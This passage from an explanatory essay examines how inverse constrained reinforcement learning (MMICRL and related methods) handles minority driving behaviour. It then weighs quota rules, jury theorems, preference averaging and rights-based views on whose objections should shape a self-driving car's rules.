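$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z)}\big[r(\tau) + \alpha_1 \ln p(z \mid \tau)\big] + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\, H[\pi(\tau \mid z)]$$

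$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \ln \varphi(s_t, a_t \mid z)\Big] \ge \varepsilon$$

Here r is the reward and H is the entropy, which measures how varied the behaviour is. The weights α₁ and α₂ come from the method's original aim of making behaviour varied overall but consistent within each type. The term ln p(z | τ) rewards a policy for behaviour that identifies its type.

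That bonus can make a policy do something permitted more often than its demonstrators do. Suppose trips differ only in whether they include a pass on the right, and permissive drivers pass on the right in 30% of trips while the others never do. A trip with a pass on the right certainly came from a permissive driver, so its bonus is zero. A trip without one came from a permissive driver with probability 0.7/1.7, or 41%, so it gets a penalty of 0.89. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the permissive type's policy would pass on the right in about 51% of trips after this adjustment, compared with 30% for the drivers it imitates.

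Qiao and colleagues replaced the bonus for a different reason. Early in training the densities are unreliable, and a low p(z | τ) produces a penalty large enough to outweigh the reward. Their final version picks the most distinctive step from each trajectory, defined as the step whose log-density under its own type most exceeds its average log-density under the other types. A policy then gets a bonus if its steps resemble its own type's distinctive steps more than those of other types. For the permissive drivers, the distinctive step would probably be the pass on the right, so this version could exaggerate the difference too.

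### Results on grids and simulated robots

The first experiments used four maps of seven by seven cells. Three maps had two types of agent with different forbidden cells, and the fourth had three types. Every agent tried to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Qiao and colleagues compared MMICRL with two baselines that fit a single constraint, Anwar and colleagues' method and a simple binary classifier. They report that the baselines could recover only one type's constraint.

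The map with three types shows this most clearly. Under the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method, the agent never broke one type's rules but broke the other two types' rules in every run. MMICRL had no violations for any of the three types, and its violation rates on the other maps were between zero and 10%. A third baseline, which identified types from single steps, had no violations on one of the maps. But an agent that hardly moves has little chance to break a rule, and this one reached the goal on that map in only a third of runs for one type and in none for the other.

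The researchers then tested four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each task, one type moved forward and the other backward, with opposed limits on horizontal position. The rates below are for the two types separately:

| Violation rate | Half-cheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier, one constraint | 100% / 67% | 33% / 67% | 62% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
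| Anwar and colleagues' method, one constraint | 100% / 50% | 0% / 67% | 79% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Types identified from single steps | 25% / 93% | 34% / 37% | 73% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| MMICRL with the original bonus | 33% / 34% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 34% | 52% / 50% |
| MMICRL, final version | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 55% / 28% | 31% / 25% |

MMICRL solved the first two tasks, but still failed often with the Swimmer and the Walker. The limits there were only 0.01 and 0.1 from the centre, compared with 3 in the other tasks, so a small wobble may have been enough to cross them. Each figure comes from just three random seeds, and some rates vary by more than 20 percentage points.

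The single-constraint baselines sometimes served one type at the other's expense and sometimes failed both. In the Ant task, Anwar and colleagues' method protected the first type completely and failed the second in two thirds of runs. In the Walker task, it failed both types every time. Under a strict pooled likelihood, opposed bans would cancel out because each type visits what the other avoids. The Walker results are at least consistent with that.

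Qiao and colleagues do not report how many demonstrations each type contributed, so it is unclear whether the recovered constraint belonged to a larger group. The results therefore do not establish that a pooled method learns the majority's rule. If the types were equally large, which constraint the method recovered may have depended on the random starting values or on which constraint was easier to learn.

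### Wrong labels and following distances

The policies and the assignment of trajectories to types depend on each other, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. To test this, Qiao and colleagues assigned 20% of the expert trajectories to the wrong type in the first round. MMICRL recovered in both the grids and the robot tasks, and the errors had no significant effect on its overall performance.

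The same rate of labelling errors corrupts a small group's data more than a large group's. If two types have 50 trajectories each and 20% of the labels are wrong, each type's data is still 80% correct. If one type has 95 trajectories and the other has five, 19 of the majority's trajectories are assigned to the small group and one of the small group's is assigned to the majority. Only four of the 23 trajectories assigned to the small group, or 17%, are then its own, so the first policy the learner trains for this group will mostly imitate the majority.

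A preliminary study tested MMICRL on the recordings of German motorway traffic. One type of car kept at least 20 metres from other vehicles, and the other kept at least 40. Under the constraints MMICRL inferred, the first type's distances were all above 20 metres and most of the second type's were above 40. A single hard constraint learned from both types would have set the limit at 20 metres, so separate constraints would matter for the more cautious type. However, the researchers specified both limits. The study shows that MMICRL can separate trips by distance, but the drivers may have kept these distances because of speed or traffic rather than to follow a rule.

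### How many types to look for

MMICRL works only with the number of types the developer sets. Qiao and colleagues tested wrong numbers on the grids. When they allowed three types but only two were present, the agent still committed no violations. When they allowed two but three were present, the average violation rate was 33%, the rate expected if the agent always violated one type's constraint and never the others'. They report that one type's constraint was indeed learned incorrectly, and that repeating the experiment did not help. They advise treating the number as an upper bound.

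But allowing a generous number of types does not guarantee that a small group gets its own. Suppose 100 drivers each make one long recording, divided into ten stretches of road. Half of them keep to the middle lane in 80% of stretches, and the other half do so in 20%. Five of the 100 also overtake on the right in 30% of stretches, while the rest never do. With two types, dividing the drivers perfectly by lane habit raises the log-likelihood by about 193, while dividing them by whether they ever overtake on the right raises it by about 47. The division by lane habit therefore fits the data better, even though nobody objects to either habit, and the five drivers who overtake on the right end up scattered across both types. A third type could separate them from the rest, unless the drivers also differ in another harmless way.

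Once the five drivers are grouped into a larger type, the constraint learned for that type does not reflect their behaviour. In an equal mixture of the whole population, they make up 5% of the drivers, so a pass on the right appears in 1.5% of stretches. If an unconstrained driver would pass on the right in 30% of stretches, the formula derived earlier for Anwar and colleagues' gradient gives the act a permissibility of 0.036. With a cut-off at 0.5, the learner forbids it. The learner would permit it only if the five shared a type with at most three other drivers.

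Some newer methods do not need the number of types in advance. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort trajectories into types before learning any rewards. A neural network summarises each trajectory as a list of numbers, so that similar trajectories get similar lists. The method then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours, treats groups with many internal links as types, and learns a reward for each group. Mone and colleagues report better clusters and rewards than a method that learns both at once, and their method can add new behaviour without retraining everything. It infers rewards, but a developer could run a constraint learner on each group instead.

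Nearest-neighbour links also make very small groups hard to separate. If every trajectory is linked to its 15 nearest neighbours, a trajectory in a group of five can have at most four links within the group, and at least 11 must lead outside it. The group can therefore never separate completely, however distinctive its behaviour. A developer looking for small minorities would have to use fewer links, which risks splitting the majority into many fragments.

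Bayesian nonparametric methods infer the number of types together with the other unknowns. Mone and colleagues say that these methods require a lot of computation and that few researchers have applied them where states and actions are continuous, as in driving. Park and colleagues introduced a nonparametric method for learning constraints in 2019, but Liu and colleagues classify it as a single-agent method.

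### Types of trip and types of person

MMICRL assigns a type to each trajectory, so one person's trajectories may end up in different types. Suppose that 95 drivers flash their headlights at slower cars on 30% of trips, five refuse to flash on principle, and each driver records one trip. Even if the learner starts with a perfect description of both groups, it cannot distinguish a refusal from an ordinary trip without a flash. Such a trip has probability 1 under the restrictive type, which forbids flashing, and 0.7 under the other. With a uniform prior, MMICRL therefore assigns all 71 or 72 trips without a flash to the restrictive type, although only five come from drivers who object to flashing.

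For this type, the learner learns the ban that the five drivers believe in, but judging by the number of trips, almost three quarters of drivers appear to share their view. A prior that reflected the true group sizes would produce the opposite error. Each trip without a flash would then have a 7% chance of coming from the restrictive group, so the learner would assign all such trips to the majority and fail to detect the minority.

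Fractional assignment avoids this dilemma. If each of the 71.5 expected trips counts as 7% restrictive, the restrictive type has a total weight of five, which is correct. Linking trips to drivers also helps. With ten trips per driver and the true prior, a driver who never flashes has a 65% chance of belonging to the restrictive type. The learner would assign about eight drivers to that type, five of them correctly. To use these links in MMICRL, a developer could multiply the densities over all of a driver's trips before choosing a type.

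A permissive minority loses data in this process. If five permissive drivers pass on the right in 30% of their trips, the other 70% look like the majority's trips, and MMICRL assigns them to the majority type. If each driver contributes one trip, the permissive type receives one or two trips on average, all with a pass on the right. MMICRL might then learn a constraint against passing on the left for these drivers.

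No rule for assigning demonstrators to types can separate people who behave identically. Qiao and colleagues' model explicitly requires different types to have different policies.

### Too few trips to show what a group permits

Suppose the learner has correctly separated five permissive drivers, with one trip each. It no longer forbids them to overtake on the right, but it now has only five trips from which to learn everything else they permit. The table gives the probability that an act all drivers consider acceptable is missing from a group's recordings:

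| Share of trips on which a driver does it | Missing from 5 trips | Missing from 20 trips | Missing from 95 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 33% | 1.2% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.8% |

If drivers perform each of 30 harmless acts on 20% of trips, the small group will seem to avoid about ten of them and the majority will seem to avoid none. Banning each of those ten acts raises the average log-likelihood of a trip by 0.22, which is above Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so the learner will forbid all ten. The five drivers would get the one freedom they care about, but also ten bans that no driver believes in.

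The threshold causes part of the problem because it applies to the average gain per trip. That average is the same for five trips as for 95, although 95 trips provide much stronger evidence. Five trips without the act are about three times as probable if the act is banned as if it is allowed, while 95 such trips are more than a billion times as probable. A developer could instead set a minimum for the total gain. If the minimum were 3, for example, the learner would need at least 14 trips before it could ban an act that free drivers perform on 20% of trips.

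This protects small groups from false bans but makes their real ones harder to detect. With five trips from a group, the method could infer a ban only on acts that free drivers perform on at least 45% of trips. Five drivers who refuse to flash their headlights, which others do on 30% of trips, would not reach the required total.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a standard statistical compromise between one estimate for everyone and a separate estimate for each group. Each group has its own estimate, but the model pulls it towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has less data.

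For constraint learning, a developer could apply this to the rate at which a group performs an act. If the group does it on m of n trips and the overall rate is r, the partially pooled rate is

$$\hat r = \frac{m + \kappa r}{n + \kappa}$$

where κ is the number of trips that the group in effect borrows from the whole population. Suppose that two of the five permissive drivers overtake on the right on their recorded trip, and that none of them performs a certain harmless act which drivers in general perform on 20% of trips. Inserting the pooled rates into the earlier formula for permissibility, and capping it at 1, gives:

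| Borrowed trips κ | Overtaking on the right | Harmless act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate constraints) | 1.00, permitted | 0, forbidden |
| 5 | 0.61, permitted | 0.44, forbidden |
| 10 | 0.39, forbidden | 0.62, permitted |

The learner permits both acts only if κ lies between about 6.3 and 6.9. A developer is unlikely to choose a value in such a narrow range by luck, and the right value differs from act to act. The range widens with more trips from the group. Partial pooling therefore reduces the number of demonstrations a small group needs, but five trips are still too few.

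It also helps a restrictive minority less. Five drivers who refuse to flash their headlights provide the same evidence as a group that happened not to flash them. With κ = 10, their permissibility for flashing is 0.55, so the learner removes their real ban. With 20 trips instead of five, it falls to 0.24 and the learner restores the ban.

A more flexible model would estimate a separate κ for each act from how much the groups vary. If many groups stop at rest areas about equally often but differ widely in how often they overtake on the right, the model should borrow heavily from other groups for the first act and little for the second. Estimating the variation requires several groups with enough data. With only one majority and one small minority, the model would have to estimate each κ from a single difference between groups.

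### A shared starting point for new groups

A method from meta-learning, in which a system learns from many related tasks how to learn a new one quickly, contains a similar pull. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give each task i its own reward, cost function and cost limit. They learn the parameters η of the task's cost function by minimising

$$G_i(\eta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \eta - \omega \rVert^2$$

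G_i measures how poorly a cost function explains the task's demonstrations, and ω is a prior that all tasks share. At λ = 0, each task has a separate cost function, and as λ grows, these functions approach a single one. If each group of drivers counts as a task, this is a form of partial pooling.

Unlike the statistical version, it pulls large and small groups equally hard toward the shared prior when λ is fixed, because G_i uses the average over a task's demonstrations. In a simplified case, η is a minimum distance, the group's own recordings suggest 40 metres, the shared prior is 20, and G_i is half the squared difference between η and 40. With λ = 1, the result is 30 metres, whether the group recorded five trips or 500. If the developer instead sets λ to 5 divided by the number of trips, the result is 30 metres for five trips, 38 for 45 and 39.8 for 500.

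Liu and Zhu prove that the error on a new task can be small if that task is close to the training tasks. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a group that disagrees with the others about the constraint. Their algorithm also relies on abundant evaluation data for each training task, so a small group would have too little data to help shape the shared prior, though it could still adapt the prior to itself. The tasks come with labels, so someone must already have sorted the drivers into groups.

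Federated learning, in which participants keep their raw data and share only what they have learned from them, does not necessarily preserve differences between participants. In *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), each participant infers a reward from local data, and the system then combines these rewards into one using a Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average that takes their geometric structure into account. Combining constraints in this way would bring back the shared constraint that separate learning is meant to avoid. A developer could skip this step and keep the local constraints, but each would then suffer from the thin coverage of its participant's data.

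A search for successors to MMICRL found no constraint-learning study that reports results for the smallest of several groups as its share of the data shrinks. An average over all demonstrations would be a poor substitute, because a method that always violated a 5% minority's constraint but never the majority's would have an overall violation rate of only 5%.

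## Whose departures should change the rule

Developers can postpone choosing between groups by learning a constraint for each, but a self-driving car that shares a motorway with all hundred drivers needs one rule for when it comes up behind a lorry. Somebody has to decide how many drivers must object before an act is forbidden. Developers may decide this without noticing, by choosing a noise rate. In the earlier calculation, a 5% noise rate alone implied a threshold of about 66 objectors.

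Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, study such thresholds in general. Under a quota rule, a group accepts a proposition if at least m members do, and m may vary between propositions. Here the proposition is "this act is forbidden", and m is the k from the opening example.

Dietrich and List prove that quota rules are the only rules that meet five conditions. The rule must work for every combination of consistent individual views, treat everyone equally, and be able to either accept or reject each proposition. Its verdict on a proposition may depend only on people's views about that proposition, and extra support must never turn acceptance into rejection. A developer who gives more weight to driving instructors, for example, violates equal treatment and is therefore not using a quota rule.

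A constraint learner also has to classify every act as exactly one of forbidden or permitted. It follows from Dietrich and List's results that the quotas for "forbidden" and "permitted" must add up to n + 1, where n is the number of demonstrators. If ten objectors out of a hundred can ban an act, permitting it takes 91 supporters.

### Three quotas for the same hundred drivers

Suppose ten of the hundred drivers think overtaking on the right is permitted, and ten different drivers think flashing headlights is forbidden. The other eighty agree with the majority on both acts.

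| Objectors needed for a ban | Overtaking on the right (90 object) | Flashing headlights (10 object) | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (veto) | forbidden | forbidden | 10 who would overtake, 90 who would flash |
| 51 (majority) | forbidden | permitted | 10 who would overtake, 10 who object to flashing |
| 100 (unanimity) | permitted | permitted | 90 who object to overtaking, 10 who object to flashing |

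Majority rule goes against 20 drivers, while each of the other two rules goes against 90, including ten on both acts. But majority rule goes against both minorities, and if the same people are in the minority on every question, it will go against them every time.

No single quota satisfies both minorities. Separate quotas for the two acts could, but a developer who set them would overrule ninety drivers on each act, so the developer would need a good reason to treat the acts this differently.

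### When a quota leaves nothing permitted

Quotas can also produce contradictions. Dietrich and List imagine a three-member government voting on whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether action is right if and only if the weapons exist. Each member is consistent, but majorities conclude that there are no weapons, that only weapons would justify action, and that the government should act.

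The risk depends on how the propositions are connected. A set of propositions is minimally inconsistent if they cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one of them were removed. Dietrich and List prove that a quota rule always gives consistent results if and only if, for every such set Z,

$$\sum_{p \in Z} m_p > n\,(|Z| - 1)$$

where |Z| is the number of propositions in the set. If all propositions have the same quota m, and z is the size of the largest such set, the condition becomes

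$$m > n - \frac{n}{z}$$

A rule that uses the same quota for everything also accepts all the logical consequences of its verdicts if and only if m = n or z is at most 2.

A lorry has broken down in front of a car, which can cross a solid line to pass on the left, use the hard shoulder, or stop in the lane. Three drivers each consider a different one of these permitted and the other two forbidden. Each option then has two objectors, so majority rule bans all three, leaving the car no permitted option. If at least one option must be permitted, the three bans form a minimally inconsistent set. With a hundred drivers, each ban then needs at least 67 objectors to avoid this outcome.

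With ten options instead of three, it needs a quota of 91, the same quota that lets ten drivers keep their freedom to overtake on the right. If every driver permits at least one of the ten options, some option has at least ten supporters, which leaves too few drivers to reach the quota and ban it.

A developer could avoid the deadlock by putting the options to a vote one at a time and letting earlier results limit later ones. The three drivers would ban the first two options they considered and have to allow the last, so the order of voting would determine which option was allowed. Dietrich and List call this path-dependence, and point out that whoever sets the order can manipulate the result.

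### The case for a low quota

The usual argument for letting a few objectors ban an act is that a wrongly permitted act may do far more damage than a wrongly forbidden one. Suppose an act is dangerous with probability h, that permitting a dangerous act costs L, and that forbidding a harmless one costs c. Forbidding it has the lower expected cost if

$$h > \frac{c}{c + L}$$

If L is 99 times c, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify changing the rule. An objector may also know something that the others don't. In Anwar and colleagues' example of the two bridges, one traveller who has seen the lion deserves more attention than 99 who haven't.

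But h is the probability of danger, which the share of people who object does not measure. One objector in a hundred may have seen a lion or may just dislike bridges. If one objection is enough to ban an act, a larger pool also makes bans on harmless acts more likely. If each driver independently has a 2% chance of objecting to a harmless act, the probability of a ban is 87% with a hundred drivers and nearly 100% with a thousand.

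Bans can be dangerous too, for example if they stop a car from using the hard shoulder to avoid a pile-up. The argument from caution is therefore convincing for acts that could kill someone and have easy alternatives, but it gives little reason to ban flashing headlights just because ten people dislike it.

### Majorities as evidence

A majority's view might deserve to prevail because it is more likely to be right. Condorcet gave this idea a mathematical form in 1785. Suppose a question has one correct answer out of two, and each of n voters, with n odd, independently finds it with probability p. The majority is right with probability

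$$P_n = \sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

If p is 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101, and its accuracy approaches certainty as n grows. If p is 0.4, the majority is right 25% and 2% of the time, so a larger group is less accurate.

The theorem makes a lopsided split look like overwhelming evidence. If both answers are initially equally plausible and p is 0.6, a vote of ninety to ten makes the majority's answer more than a hundred trillion times as probable as the minority's. Almost all of this confidence comes from assuming that the drivers vote independently. If the ninety drivers learned from the same manual and repeat what it says, their votes count as one. A manual that is right 80% of the time gives odds of four to one, however many people have read it.

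Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the truth itself to be the latest common cause of all the votes. But jurors in a trial see the same evidence, which may mislead all of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. For example, drivers who discuss accidents with each other may learn from it, but they also pick up each other's mistakes.

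The assumption that a question has a correct answer matters even more here. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* describes it as the main metaphysical assumption behind all such theorems. "Does overtaking on the right cause more crashes?" has a correct answer, and the view of a large majority is some evidence about it if the drivers have relevant experience. "Is it rude to flash one's headlights?" may have no answer apart from what people in a given country accept. A majority can then establish the custom, but it doesn't show that the minority is mistaken.

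### Averaging instead of voting

A developer could try to avoid an all-or-nothing verdict by averaging people's values. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2017) proposes this for the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The method uses about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people to infer how much weight each person gives to features of the outcomes, then averages these weights across everyone.

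Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what the average does to a minority. In their model, all members of the majority have the same weights θ_A, and all members of the minority, a share α of the population, have the weights θ_D. Both sets of weights are vectors of length one. The average points in the direction of

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_D$$

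When the groups disagree about a case, the minority gets its way less often than its share of the population would suggest, and the gap widens as the groups disagree about more cases. For a minority of 10%, the model implies a success rate of 9.7% if the groups disagree about one case in six, 7.0% if they disagree about half, and 2.3% if they disagree about five in six.

People may also exaggerate their views to pull the average towards them. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true preferences. The two groups may never settle on reports that neither gains by changing, but if they do, the majority wins every dispute. Ordinary quota rules don't reward such exaggeration. Dietrich and List prove that nobody can change the verdict on any proposition to match her own view by misstating her judgments.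 With a majority quota, though, the majority still wins every dispute.

Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight separately lets the majority win every dispute, even if everyone is honest. Choosing one person at random and following her preferences gives a 10% minority its way 10% of the time and leaves nobody with a reason to lie. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance. On a motorway, random choice would also be dangerous if other drivers could not tell which rule a car was following.

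A defender of averaging could reply that the minority would win no disputes by majority vote, so 7% is an improvement. She could also question whether a group's influence should be proportional to its size. If a tenth of the population wanted cars to spare people of one race first, fairness would not require cars to do so in a tenth of accidents. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises this problem for any way of combining preferences. What people prefer is a fact about them, and the preferences of a majority, like those of a minority, may come from personal desires or prejudice.

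### Conduct that harms nobody

Suppose one driver in a hundred always takes the slow coast road because she likes the view. The other 99 have different tastes or less time, so their choices are not evidence that she is doing anything wrong. Someone who values liberty would reject any quota of objections for forbidding acts of this kind, even a quota of 100, because a unanimous objection would still give other people no authority over her route.

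This argument needs a boundary around a person's own affairs. *Liberalism and Individual Preferences* gives the example of choosing whether a neighbour is executed without trial. Nobody would call the right to make that choice a liberal one, because the outcome does not concern the chooser in the required personal way. Overtaking on the right is closer to the boundary than taking the coast road, but it falls outside because a driver in the left lane may move right without expecting anyone there.

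Even a small protected sphere can conflict with other principles. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, illustrated this with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, known as the prude and the lewd. The prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd read it. The lewd wants somebody to read it, and would most enjoy making the prude read it.

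| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | nobody reads it | the prude reads it | the lewd reads it |
| The lewd | the prude reads it | the lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

If each person decides about his own reading, the prude can insist that the book going unread is better than his reading it, and the lewd can insist that his reading it is better than the book going unread. The lewd's reading it is therefore better than the prude's. But both of them prefer the prude to read it, so a rule that respects unanimous preferences must also rank the prude's reading it above the lewd's. The ranking is then circular, and every outcome is worse than some other.

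Sen proved that this is a general problem. If a rule respects every unanimous preference and lets at least two people each decide between at least one pair of outcomes, there are some sets of preferences for which it cannot find a best outcome. One response is to seek unanimity only when choosing the code of rights, and then leave each person's own affairs to that person. The lewd person would then read the book, even though both people would have preferred that the prude read it.

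Demonstrations largely avoid the paradox, because they record what people do themselves, not what they want others to do. The paradox could return if a developer let people mark each other's trips as unacceptable, because the 99 drivers could then object to the coast road.

### Protection that does not depend on numbers

On a country road, ten of a hundred road users ride horses and the other ninety drive cars. The riders never pass a horse at speed, because it may bolt and throw its rider, but most of the drivers do. Majority rule and a rule that requires unanimity for a ban both permit fast passing, but only because few people ride.

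Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers a reason not to decide such a case by counting people. Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person, however much it would benefit others. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* illustrates this with a sheriff who could prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people by executing one innocent person. Rights as constraints forbid the execution, whereas if rights were goals, the sheriff might have to violate one right to prevent ten violations.

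According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the argument starts from the fact that people live separate lives. A person may accept pain at the dentist because it spares that same person worse pain later. When a horse rider bears a risk so that drivers can save time, the benefit goes to other people. In Nozick's words, "There is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others."

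The encyclopedia also gives the utilitarian reply that it may be rational to reduce total costs whoever bears them. The visit to the dentist would then be the special case with one person. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects instead that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". One could accept that the riders' safety counts for more than a sum of costs and benefits would suggest, and still let an ambulance pass a horse quickly.

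A developer who accepts the argument still has to decide which objections express rights. If every objection did, everyone would have a veto. The drivers who overtake on the right claim a liberty, meaning that they have no duty to refrain, whereas the riders claim that other people have a duty towards them. The riders' claim needs more support because it restricts what others may do. The danger of a fall provides that support, but a dislike of flashing headlights would not. This reasoning does not depend on how many people make the claim.

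### Different rules for different acts

The right rule therefore depends on whom an act affects. A separate constraint for each passenger makes most sense for choices such as the cabin temperature or whether to take the motorway or the coast road. For acts that put others at risk, the developer needs a common rule, with a lower quota for a ban where the possible harm is severe. Protections such as the riders' should not be subject to a quota.

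The same manoeuvre can fall under different rules in different places. A passenger who enjoys fast cornering can accept the risk to herself on an empty private track, but she cannot waive the rights of a cyclist on a public road. A learned constraint can represent this difference because whether it forbids an action can depend on the state, which can include who is nearby.

Such a division does not remove all disagreement. Drivers may dispute whether overtaking on the right endangers anyone, and accident records are better evidence on that than votes. They may also dispute how much risk one person may impose on another. Driving data cannot settle that, but the people exposed to the risk have a stronger claim to take part in the decision than people who merely disapprove. Feffer and colleagues similarly argue that better voting mechanisms alone cannot reconcile conflicting values, and that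 the people concerned need ways to discuss them.

### Acts are not opinions about acts

All these rules take people's judgments as input, but demonstrations contain only behaviour. A driver who is late may overtake on the right even though she thinks it is wrong. Another may think it is harmless but avoid it for fear of a fine.

The difference can reverse the developer's decision. Suppose 60 of 100 drivers believe that overtaking on the right is forbidden, 40 believe that it is permitted, and the developer requires 67 objectors for a ban. Only 60 object, so the act should be permitted. But if 20 of the 40 avoid it because of the fine, and 10 of the 60 do it when they are late, the recordings will show 30 drivers who overtake on the right and 70 who never do. A developer who counts those 70 as objectors will ban it.

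More recordings of the same drivers would confirm the figure of 70 but would not correct the error. Recordings from a road without fines might reveal some of the 20, but the ten who overtake when they are late would still look like supporters. The developer has to ask drivers what they believe in order to apply the quota to their beliefs.
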